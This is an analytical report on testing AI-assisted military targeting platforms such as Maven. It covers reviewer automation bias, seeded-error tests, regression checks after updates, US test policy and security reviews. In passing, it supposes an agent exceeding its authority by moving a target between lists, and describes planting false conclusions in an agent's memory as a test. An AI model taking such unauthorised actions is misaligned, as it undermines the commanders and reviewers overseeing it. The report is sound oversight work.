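Testers need to test the complete chain of steps as well as each step separately, because the accuracy of the individual steps does not show how often the whole chain is right. If an agent takes ten steps and each is right 95 percent of the time, multiplication gives a chance of about 60 percent that all ten are right. The true figure could be higher, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake, or lower, because one misreading can cause errors in every step after it.

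Testers should also decide in advance which sources a competent analyst would consult, and score whether the agent consulted them, because an agent can give a correct answer after an inadequate search. Suppose an agent correctly reports no sign of civilian use at a depot, but its log shows that it searched only the old target database and never opened an image. It would have given the same answer about the school in Minab. Richard and colleagues give a similar example of a maritime system that decides for itself which gaps in the picture to fill, so the completeness of the picture depends on the system under test.

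Warnings can also disappear when agents pass summaries to each other. If each summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping the word "possibly", the word has a 73 percent chance of remaining after three summaries. To test for this, put one uncertain report and one disqualifying fact into the first step, then check after every handover whether the uncertainty and the fact are still there. The log should also show whether an agent exceeded its authority, such as by moving a target to another list.

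An agent's memory needs a separate test. In one of the paper's examples, a system passes its earlier guesses to the next shift along with real observations, without marking which is which. Its software version has not changed, so nothing triggers a new test. A tester can give the same files to an agent with an empty memory and to one with a month of ordinary use, then compare the answers. The tester can also plant a false conclusion in the memory of a training copy to see how long it lasts and whether a correction removes it.

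The researchers ran no experiments and argue mostly from how agents work. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already do some of what public documents lack. Their advice to make narrow claims is still sound. Testers cannot show that an agent is "reliable for targeting", but they may be able to show that, with a fixed list of sources and English-language files of up to 50 pages, it reports at least 90 percent of disqualifying facts. If the command then adds a source or a language, it can see at once that the evidence no longer covers how it uses the agent.

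### The software that re-checks targets

Before Minab, software checked old imagery only if a person became suspicious. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they noticed an anomaly, send the target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab.

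Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir, quoted by Erfan, says the software looks for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for errors that human reviewers missed.

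These accounts include no catch rate or false-alarm rate. They also do not specify which model does the re-reading, or whether it examines every target or only those a user submits. Which targets it examines may matter more than which model is used, because an automatic check of every target would no longer depend on somebody first noticing a problem.

To measure how well the software finds errors, testers need target files with known disqualifying errors, mixed with files for sound targets. The most useful flawed files are real ones that human reviewers approved and that later proved wrong, since Palantir promises to find what people missed. Invented errors can fill the gaps, but they tend to be easier to find. Catching all of 29 bad targets would barely support a claim of a 90 percent catch rate.

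Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets should be disqualified. The software flags 14 of them, a catch rate of 70 percent, and also flags 98 of the 980 sound targets, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Only one alert in eight is correct. That would be poor precision for nominating targets, but it could be acceptable here, because a false alarm takes perhaps half an hour to check, whereas people die if the software misses a school. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the software would produce 38 alerts a day, or 19 hours of work. Somebody has to do that work, and Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

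When testers sort the bad targets by where the evidence of the error is, they find the most important weakness, which the overall catch rate doesn't show. These results are invented.

| Where the evidence is | Bad targets | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| In the target's own file | 40 | 36 |
| In another source the software reads | 30 | 21 |
| Only in sources it does not read | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

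A supplier that tested only the errors in the first row could truthfully report a catch rate of 90 percent. The analyst's unconnected 2019 note about the Minab school would have been in the third row. Software that re-read only the database entry would have repeated the entry's error, unless it flagged the entry for being old. Flagging old entries could explain the three catches in that row.

For the same reason, a second check may add much less than its own score suggests. Suppose human reviewers miss 30 of 100 bad targets and the software misses 40. If their misses were unrelated, about 12 bad targets would get past both. If the reviewers missed all 30 because of outdated records that the software also uses, all 30 would get past both. Testers should count the bad targets that both miss.

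Testers can run the software twice on the same files, once with only the official databases and once with new imagery and public sources added. The difference between the two catch rates would show how much the extra sources contribute and whether that justifies the greater exposure to hostile text.

Minab is now a poor test case because the training data of a language model trained after February 2026 probably includes reports that the building was a school. The model could use those reports to flag the target without finding anything in the file. Testers should use sites that never appeared in the news, and remove any information dated after the day the command had to decide.

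The wording on the screen needs checking too. "No problems found" sounds like verification, even if the software had only one old record to read. It would be more honest to show the sources the software searched and the date of the newest image.

An alert does not by itself stop a strike or correct a database record. Pentagon officials stress that Maven cannot remove a target on its own, and The Yeshiva World reports that it cannot correct the authoritative databases either. An auditor should follow a sample of alerts and record how many of them people answered before the planned strike time, what happened to the rest, and how many led to a corrected entry. If the entry stays wrong, another system that uses the same database can nominate the building as a target again.

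## Testing whether human reviewers catch the software's errors

Armed forces answer most worries about these platforms by pointing out that a person approves every target. The approval is a safeguard only if that person notices the software's errors, and approval records alone do not show how often reviewers do.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. One review team rejects 30 of the wrong ones and no good ones, so 20 of the 970 targets it approves are wrong. That is 2.1 percent, compared with 5 percent without review. A second team rejects 30 nominations at random. On average it catches one or two errors, and about 5 percent of its approvals are still wrong. A command that counts only approvals and rejections cannot tell the teams apart, because both approved 970 targets. It needs the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, which is 60 percent for the first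 team and about 3 percent for the second.

If e is the share of nominations that are wrong, c the catch rate and w the share of good nominations that reviewers reject, then

share of approvals that are wrong = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − w))

Rejecting more targets does not by itself make the approved list safer. If the careful team also rejected 10 percent of the good nominations, it would approve 875 targets, and the same 20 errors would make up 2.3 percent of them.

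### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice even when it is right. Both have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because crews by habit left the automatic settings on. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 passengers. Its combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected that answer, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

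Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and it was randomly right or wrong.

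Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some of the advice was right, so these rates measure how readily people followed the AI, which is not quite the same as how often it misled them.

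Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 percent. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was human or an AI made little difference.

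The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is doubtful. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was random, about 260 of the cadets' trials should have remained, but the total is 516, nearly every easier trial with AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to have counted some cadets as rejecting the AI's advice when they were right from the start and the AI agreed with them. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring agreement and disagreement separately.

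Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for about two-thirds of a second each. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, then they answered again and decided whether to fire.

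When the robot's answer differed from theirs, participants reversed their answers in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The robot's appearance mattered little, since participants reversed their answers 65 percent of the time even when a machine displayed its differing answer in a plain text box.

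*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closest to testing real reviewers. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a targeting system's interface. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the study's researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

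These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Holbrook's participants could not look at the evidence again, so they could only compare the robot's answer with a vague memory. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident to begin with (49 percent, against 66 percent for those who did not). In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check for themselves, and they deferred less. A reviewer who can open the original image is better able to catch errors than one who sees only a label.

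None of the tasks closely resembles target review, and Holbrook and colleagues state that theirs was never meant to. The aircraft task has two possible answers and a time limit of seconds, whereas a reviewer reads a folder of conflicting reports and answers to a commander who wants targets. That task also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software gave no alert. The Israeli experiments had the right kind of people and a realistic screen, but they measured willingness to approve strikes, and someone who distrusts software in general can still fail to notice that a particular building is a clinic.

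A command has to measure what share of the software's errors its own reviewers catch. Asking reviewers whether they defer to the machine isn't enough, because people may not know what swayed them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but some may have done so without realizing it.

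### Interfaces that hide uncertainty

Reviewers cannot take the model's uncertainty into account if the screen does not show it. Suppose a model gives a 55 percent chance that a vehicle is a launcher and a 40 percent chance that it is a crane lorry. If the screen shows only "launcher", the reviewer does not see the best reason to look again.

War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" that is worse than ordinary automation bias. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives and shows only one "best" target, so paying closer attention does not help the commander. A test that starts from the nominated target will miss this problem, so testers should also examine a sample of the candidates and explanations that the software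 discarded.

Testers can measure the effect of a display by giving the same flawed files to two groups of reviewers, one using the standard screen and the other using a screen that also shows alternatives, confidence scores and dates. They should compare the screens by the share of errors reviewers catch, because an explanation can increase trust without improving detection. Extra detail made Israeli personnel as willing to approve the software's recommendations as a human officer's, which is an improvement only if the recommendations merit approval. Kahn and colleagues note research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

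### Designing a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test inserts known mistakes into a batch of files and counts how many the reviewers catch. The mistakes should resemble those the platform makes, such as an outdated record of a building's use, coordinates for the house next door, one observation that appears as three reports, or a summary that leaves out families at the target building. The platform's past errors are the best source. Some cases should test whether reviewers notice what the software missed, such as an unflagged school beside a target.

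Before using a case, testers should have two or three experienced analysts try to find the error, with unlimited time and the same access as ordinary reviewers. If none of them can, the case measures a gap in the data, and testers should count it separately. The analysts can also grade the cases by difficulty, so that a supplier or commander cannot raise the score by choosing easy ones. Every flawed file should have a correct version that is otherwise identical. Half of the reviewers see the flawed version and half see the correct one. Comparing the two groups shows whether reviewers spotted the error or tend to reject that kind of target anyway.

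The share of seeded errors also affects the result, because reviewers who find a mistake in every twentieth file will look harder than reviewers who haven't seen one for a month. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A more accurate model could therefore increase the share of approvals that are wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors. Then 4.3 percent of approvals are wrong. If an improved model halves the errors but reviewers relax and catch only 10 percent of them, the figure rises to 4.5 percent. This possibility is a reason to repeat the test whenever the models improve, and to keep seeded errors rare, which means spreading the test over weeks.

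Catching 30 of 50 errors gives a catch rate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 72 percent. In the example of 1,000 nominations, the share of wrong approvals would then be between about 1.4 and 2.8 percent. The interval should be wider if only a few reviewers handled all the files, since one careless person would account for many of the misses.

The test measures the catch rate but not the share of real nominations that are wrong, because the testers chose the number of errors. Estimating that share requires tracing a random sample of real targets. If reviewers caught 60 percent of errors, wrong approvals would make up 0.4 percent of the approved list if 1 percent of nominations were wrong, and 9 percent if 20 percent were.

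Seeded files must never enter a live system, where somebody could act on one. They are safest in a training copy of the platform that receives data from the live system but cannot send anything back or transmit orders. The false targets should be at invented sites on a test range, not at real addresses. Each record should carry a hidden mark that blocks every export function from sending it, and the testers should try to export a harmless dummy record before they load anything else. One person outside the reviewers' chain of command should keep the list of seeded files and confirm afterwards that staff have deleted them all.

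Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which files are false. Even so, people tend to be more careful in a training room. To see how much this matters, testers can replay a past day at its original pace and compare the time reviewers spend per file with the live logs. If reviewers spend nine minutes on a file in the test and two minutes in operations, the measured catch rate is probably too high. To avoid this problem, a separate team can also re-examine a random sample of real approvals before any strike, without knowing the original decisions.

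### Review time and staffing

The number of reviewers a command needs on a given day is

reviewers = targets × hours per target / hours per shift

For 1,000 targets in a day and 12-hour shifts, the sum is as follows.

| Time per target | Analyst-hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 7 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 |

This assumes that reviewers do nothing else and that targets arrive evenly. If reviewers spend only 60 percent of a shift on review, meeting the two-hour standard takes 278 people. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, it would take 57 people doing nothing else. An auditor can use the number of targets and the duty roster to calculate the most time reviewers could have spent on each target. Some reviews may predate the war, so the auditor should use the logs to date each one.

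The 20-second row comes from Gaza. *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader comment on Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), repeats reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could get through the system's reported 37,000 names in about 17 shifts. The army disputes such accounts. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Both explanations could be true, since a commander can accept a high error rate and reviewers can also rush. Time stamps would show how long reviews took, but the army has not published any.

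There is no public figure for how long people spent reviewing each target in the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Albergotti writes that hours or days became minutes. Both descriptions cover work such as moving data between systems, so they don't show that a person approved a target in seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review targets was "exceedingly small", but he gave no number. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target.

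A command that wants to know how long its own reviewers spend on each file should record when they open it, which sources they open and when they decide. The average review time can mislead, because a few difficult cases that take hours will hide hundreds that take seconds. It would be better to report the median and the fastest tenth of review times, and to count approvals in which the reviewer never opened the original image.

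### Remedies and the evidence for them

The remedy with the most research behind it is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's answer. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. In their own study, however, participants had already recorded an answer, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

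Recording a reviewer's first answer is still worthwhile because testers can then measure the software's influence by counting how often reviewers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On a real platform, the software has usually chosen the site, so the reviewer cannot start without any input from it. But the screen can hide the label, score and summary until the reviewer has written down what the building appears to be.

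Long use of the software may also erode this independence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. A reviewer who has used the platform for a year may likewise repeat the model's mistakes without seeing its answer. Testers should therefore compare experienced users with analysts of similar skill who have never used the software.

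A second reviewer helps most when they have different sources from the first. In the opening example, 20 wrong targets got through. If a second reviewer also caught 60 percent of errors, independently of the first, 8 would remain among 958 approvals, or 0.8 percent. But if nothing in the folder reveals the mistake in 15 of the 20 cases, a second reviewer with the same folder would catch only about 3 errors, and 17 would remain. The second reviewer should therefore have fresh imagery or public sources and should not see that a colleague has already approved the target. This recommendation rests on the arithmetic, since none of the experiments above tested it.

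Requiring reviewers to give written reasons has weaker support. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Writing a reason might encourage that, but reviewers might also repeat a stock phrase such as "consistent with military use" or submit a paragraph drafted by the platform's language model. Narrow questions are harder to answer by rote. The form could ask for the newest evidence of the building's current use, the date of that evidence, and the most likely innocent explanation. Auditors can then count near-identical answers and check whether the cited evidence exists.

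Limiting how quickly reviewers must work through files is the most direct remedy for rushed reviews and the one commanders welcome least. To set the limit, testers give groups of reviewers the same kinds of flawed files but different amounts of time. In an invented example, reviewers catch 20 percent of errors in five minutes, 55 percent in half an hour and 60 percent in two hours. Half an hour per file would then give most of the benefit with a quarter of the staff that two hours would need. The command could cap the number of files per reviewer per shift accordingly and make the remaining targets wait.

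Waiting carries a risk, since a launcher that moves away can fire later. The limit should therefore be stricter for buildings, which stay in place, than for vehicles. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard applies to a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause after grave civilian harm. A command could adopt a narrower rule of its own and suspend approvals of one type of target when reviewers' catch rate for that type falls below a set level.

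Testers should compare any of these remedies with current practice by assigning reviewers to one or the other at random. They would need about 80 seeded errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent. They should also count wrongly rejected targets, because a procedure that led reviewers to reject everything would catch every error.

### Using the saved time on harder cases

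Supporters of the software can fairly answer worries about speed by saying that much of the time it saves was never spent on judgement. According to *Kill Chain*, an essay on Project Maven, Jack Shanahan complained that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks, and the idea was to automate the watching so that people could think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, "in a perfect world", staff could spend more time on matters such as compliance with the laws of war.

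Software that speeds up the review of simple targets can give reviewers more time for the others. If the 167 reviewers have 2,000 hours for 1,000 targets, they have an average of two hours for each. If 800 of the targets are simple cases, such as runways, and the software assembles the evidence well enough that each takes ten minutes to review, those 800 take 133 hours. That leaves more than nine hours for each of the other 200.

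For this to work, the command has to let reviewers keep the hours the software saves. It may prefer to strike more targets or cut staff. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and a system that generates 50 in a day. He argues that forces will then carry out some lawful attacks they previously lacked the capacity for. An auditor can compare the hours spent per difficult target before and after the software arrived.

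The cases also have to be sorted correctly. A former barracks that is now a school may look like a simple case, and it would then get ten minutes of review instead of nine hours. Some of the seeded errors should therefore go into the cases sorted as simple, where reviewers least expect them.

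## Operational testing before release and after every update

A platform with accurate detectors, current data and careful reviewers can still fail in use if the network drops out, a feed arrives late, or busy analysts never open the screen with the warning. In an operational test, ordinary users work with the whole platform under realistic conditions, and testers measure how well those users do their job with it. Because the software keeps changing, the command also needs a shorter set of tests to repeat with every update.

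### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental tests check whether the software meets its specification. The supplier and the programme office run most of them while the software is still changing, and fix faults as they go. Operational tests come later, and people outside the programme judge the results. US law defines them as field tests "under realistic combat conditions" by "typical military users". The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests for the Pentagon and reports to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2012 Annual Report* reduces operational testing to one question: "can a unit equipped with the system accomplish the mission?"

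The same report explains why meeting a specification is not enough. The main requirements for one ground combat vehicle were that it seat nine people, fit in a transport aircraft and carry a particular radio, and a passenger van could have met them all. A targeting platform could likewise load a map in two seconds and export coordinates in the right format while half of its building records were ten years out of date.

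An operational test for a targeting cell might run for three days on a range. The organisers set out launchers, decoys, crane lorries and a mock clinic. An opposing team moves the vehicles and jams the network. Some cells use the platform and others use the tools it would replace, all on normal shifts. The testers count correct, wrong and missed targets and record how long each cell took.

In 2012, DOT&E advised testers to measure how far a weapon lands from its target instead of estimating the probability of a hit, because this takes about a third as many trials. The same approach would suit errors in a platform's coordinates. DOT&E also criticised testers who cover many conditions and then report a single average, which discards most of what they learned.

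### What US rules require of a targeting platform

The Pentagon has made the Software Acquisition Pathway its standard route for buying software. DoD Instruction 5000.87, which governs the pathway, requires programmes to produce a test strategy and a cybersecurity strategy during planning, then build, test and release software with their users in rapid cycles. DoD Instruction 5000.89 sets the general rules for testing. If a programme is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E must approve its operational test plan, so an assessor should ask early whether the platform is on the list.

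The Chief Digital and AI Office, which now runs the Maven Smart System, gives the most detailed advice on AI in its 2024 test guidance.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined how well these documents fit together by taking an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning phase and noting where the rules gave usable instructions. The rules worked for frequent releases and general cybersecurity, but were weak or missing on managing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it, and dealing with drift, which is the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. The supplementary guidance filled only some of these gaps.

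A programme office could therefore satisfy Instruction 5000.87 without writing down how far accuracy may fall before it must withdraw a model. The study compares only documents, and some offices may do more in practice than the rules require. An assessor can check by asking the office for its withdrawal threshold and the name of the person who enforces it.

DoD Directive 3000.09 is stricter, but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing before fielding. After later changes, it requires regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new software, to check that safety features still work. Software that recommends a target to a person is largely outside the directive, even if the person approves nearly everything it recommends. That distinction is harder to justify when a platform also sends its data straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer,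 as in the example Palantir gave Janes.

Some of these rules can also be waived. The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 reportedly created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and described testing and certification as obstacles to faster fielding. The two instructions, the directive and the AI office's guidance are all policy, so such a board could waive much of what they require, but not the operational tests that Congress has written into law. An assessor should ask for a list of every waiver the platform has received, with the reason for each and any check that replaced the missing test.

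### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress has been considering whether to extend the rules to decision support. A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The draft names target development as an example. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight in the same article but worried that the Pentagon would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

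The draft would require operational testing in proportion to the risk, records that auditors can trace, and periodic review of approved systems. According to the committee's summary, updates would get "rapid revalidation", but the provision itself would require procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models or data. The Pentagon could therefore comply with a fast procedure that tests very little. Under the draft, it also need not suspend any current programme while it writes the policies, so Maven could continue as before.

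Another section sets a goal of putting new AI models on Pentagon-wide platforms within 30 days of their public release. It keeps the existing test requirements, but a month is little time to meet them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on 10 June. That version would require records of the data and logic behind target selection and a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The committee describes the measure in its summary as putting the existing review process for autonomous weapons and AI into statute. A future defence secretary could then not simply waive the process.

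None of this was law in early December 2026. The full House had passed its version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December both chambers released new texts that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a government funding measure.

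The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on DOT&E's deputies and annual reports and on an alternative test pathway for certain programmes. The targeting provisions described above come from the earlier committee drafts. Negotiators often drop or rewrite such provisions, so an assessor should cite them only from the enacted law.

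### Public evidence on Maven, and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes, though it does list the Global Command and Control System, an older programme for sharing a common picture of operations. The report covers the year to September 2025, before the order to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which may explain the omission. The programme did hire MORSE Corporation to test its algorithms, so the omission does not mean that Maven went untested. But outsiders cannot learn from those lists whether ordinary users can do the job with it.

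In the report's introduction, DOT&E says it wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from early versions already in service. This makes sense for measuring crashes and response times, which the software can log automatically. It is riskier for measuring wrong targets, because a supplier may have chosen the test files. An evaluation that reuses a supplier's results should show them separately and state who chose the test cases.

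The best-known public results come from Scarlet Dragon, the Army exercises in which Maven took shape. They included real soldiers and, at least once, live fire, which many software tests lack. C4ISRNet reported at least ten rounds, so the team could find and fix problems between them.

The famous results, a target passed in under a minute and 20 soldiers doing the work of more than 2,000, do not measure correctness. In the first exercise, the algorithm detected the inflatable tank in its only attempt, which is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 percent. The soldiers had also helped to develop the software, so they were not typical users.

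As with Lavender's longer lists, faster targeting can produce more wrong targets even if the error rate stays the same. CSET reported that the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The organisers could have checked whether nominations were correct with little extra effort, because they knew where everything on the range was. Future exercises could add unannounced decoys and civilian sites, and publish both the time taken and the share of nominations that were wrong.

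### The 2012 dispute over DCGS-A and Palantir

An earlier Army dispute shows how test results can become hard to trust. In 2012 the Army was developing its own fusion system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), but some units in Afghanistan preferred Palantir's software and asked for more of it.

In an August memo on that year's operational test of DCGS-A, the Army's test command reportedly judged the system effective with significant limitations, not suitable, and not survivable. "Suitable" means reliable and practical enough for soldiers to operate and maintain, and "survivable" includes the ability to withstand cyberattack. The memo reportedly recorded server failures about every five and a half hours. If failures came at random at that rate, the system would have had an 11 percent chance of getting through a 12-hour shift without one.

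The same test command had meanwhile assessed Palantir in Afghanistan. According to press accounts from the time, the command reported in April 2012 that 96 percent of the personnel surveyed found the software effective, and it recommended installing more of it. The command then withdrew the report, told recipients to destroy their copies, and reissued it in May without that recommendation. Members of Congress suspected that officials were protecting DCGS-A. The Army investigated and said it found no improper suppression, according to Wired.

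The Army may have had a legitimate reason for the change. A survey showing that users like a product does not necessarily justify a recommendation to buy more of it. DCGS-A had been through a formal test that counted failures, while much of the published case for Palantir rested on users' opinions, so the results were not comparable. A fair test would have had the same analysts use both systems on the same data and tasks.

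Even if the correction was justified, the order to destroy the first version made it look like a cover-up. A test organisation should keep every version of a report it issues, mark what changed, and record who asked for the change and why. This should apply equally to reports that favour the supplier and those that favour the government's own product.

### Security testing and the NGC2 memo

A fusion platform holds secrets from many sources, so an operational test has to include an attempt to steal or alter them. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype is a recent example of what a security review can find. Anduril leads the team that built it, which includes Palantir.

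In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo, which Reuters reported on the following month. He warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment.

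The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

These replies are compatible with the memo. Reviewers are supposed to find faults in a prototype, and the Army may have fixed them within weeks. But a clean result for one company's product does not show whether the combined system limits access correctly, since that depends on how the integrator connects the parts. A dated retest of the whole prototype, with each original finding marked as fixed or open, would have been a better answer than any of the three statements.

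Some of these checks need no special skill on a targeting platform. Testers can create accounts with different clearances in a training copy of the platform and try to open the same target folder from each. They can also alter a coordinate and see whether the log records who did it. A specialist team should attempt the harder attacks, such as changing a record without leaving a trace or entering through a small application that a unit built itself. Testers should repeat the access and logging checks after every update, because a new connection between two databases can expose one to all the users of the other.

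### A release procedure for updates

An update is any change that could alter what users see. This includes new models and changes to an alert threshold, a language model's instructions, the rule for matching records, or a data feed. If the command tests only new software versions, it will miss most other updates.

The first step is to run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of cases, called the regression set, which the supplier never sees. The set should include ordinary cases, every serious past error, and some cases that no version may get wrong, such as known schools and clinics. Using the same cases for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, because the update fixed 5 errors and introduced 25. If each change were equally likely to be a fix or a new error, the chance of 25 or more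 new errors among those 30 changes would be about 1 in 6,000.

A fixed set slowly becomes unrepresentative, so testers should add new cases regularly and report the results for old and new cases separately.

The new version then goes through a trial run, in which it receives live data while the old version remains in use. The software records the new version's outputs but does not show them to anyone making decisions. Suppose the versions agree on 4,700 outputs and disagree on 300. Checking the 300 shows which version is better, but both may be wrong in the same way about some of the other 4,700. Testers should therefore also check a random sample of those to estimate how often the new version is wrong. A trial run also cannot show how reviewers will react to the new version. Testing that requires seeded errors in a training copy.

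The number of outputs to check depends on how small a rise in errors the command needs to detect. For a rise from an error rate of p₁ to p₂, the approximate number for each version is

n = (1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constants give a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These results are illustrative.

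| Rise in error rate | Checked outputs per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 110 |
| 2% to 7% | 210 |
| 2% to 4% | 900 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,000 |

A team that can check 30 outputs a day needs a month to detect a doubling of the error rate from 2 to 4 percent. If the supplier updates the model every week, the team can check only 210 outputs of each version, enough to detect a rise to 7 percent but probably not a rise to 4 percent. The command then has to hire more checkers, take fewer updates, or knowingly accept the risk of missing the smaller rise.

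Small declines are even harder to detect. If each update raised the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, testers would need more than 60,000 checks to detect a single increase, yet ten updates would double the rate from 2 to 4 percent. Testers should therefore compare each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the one just before it.

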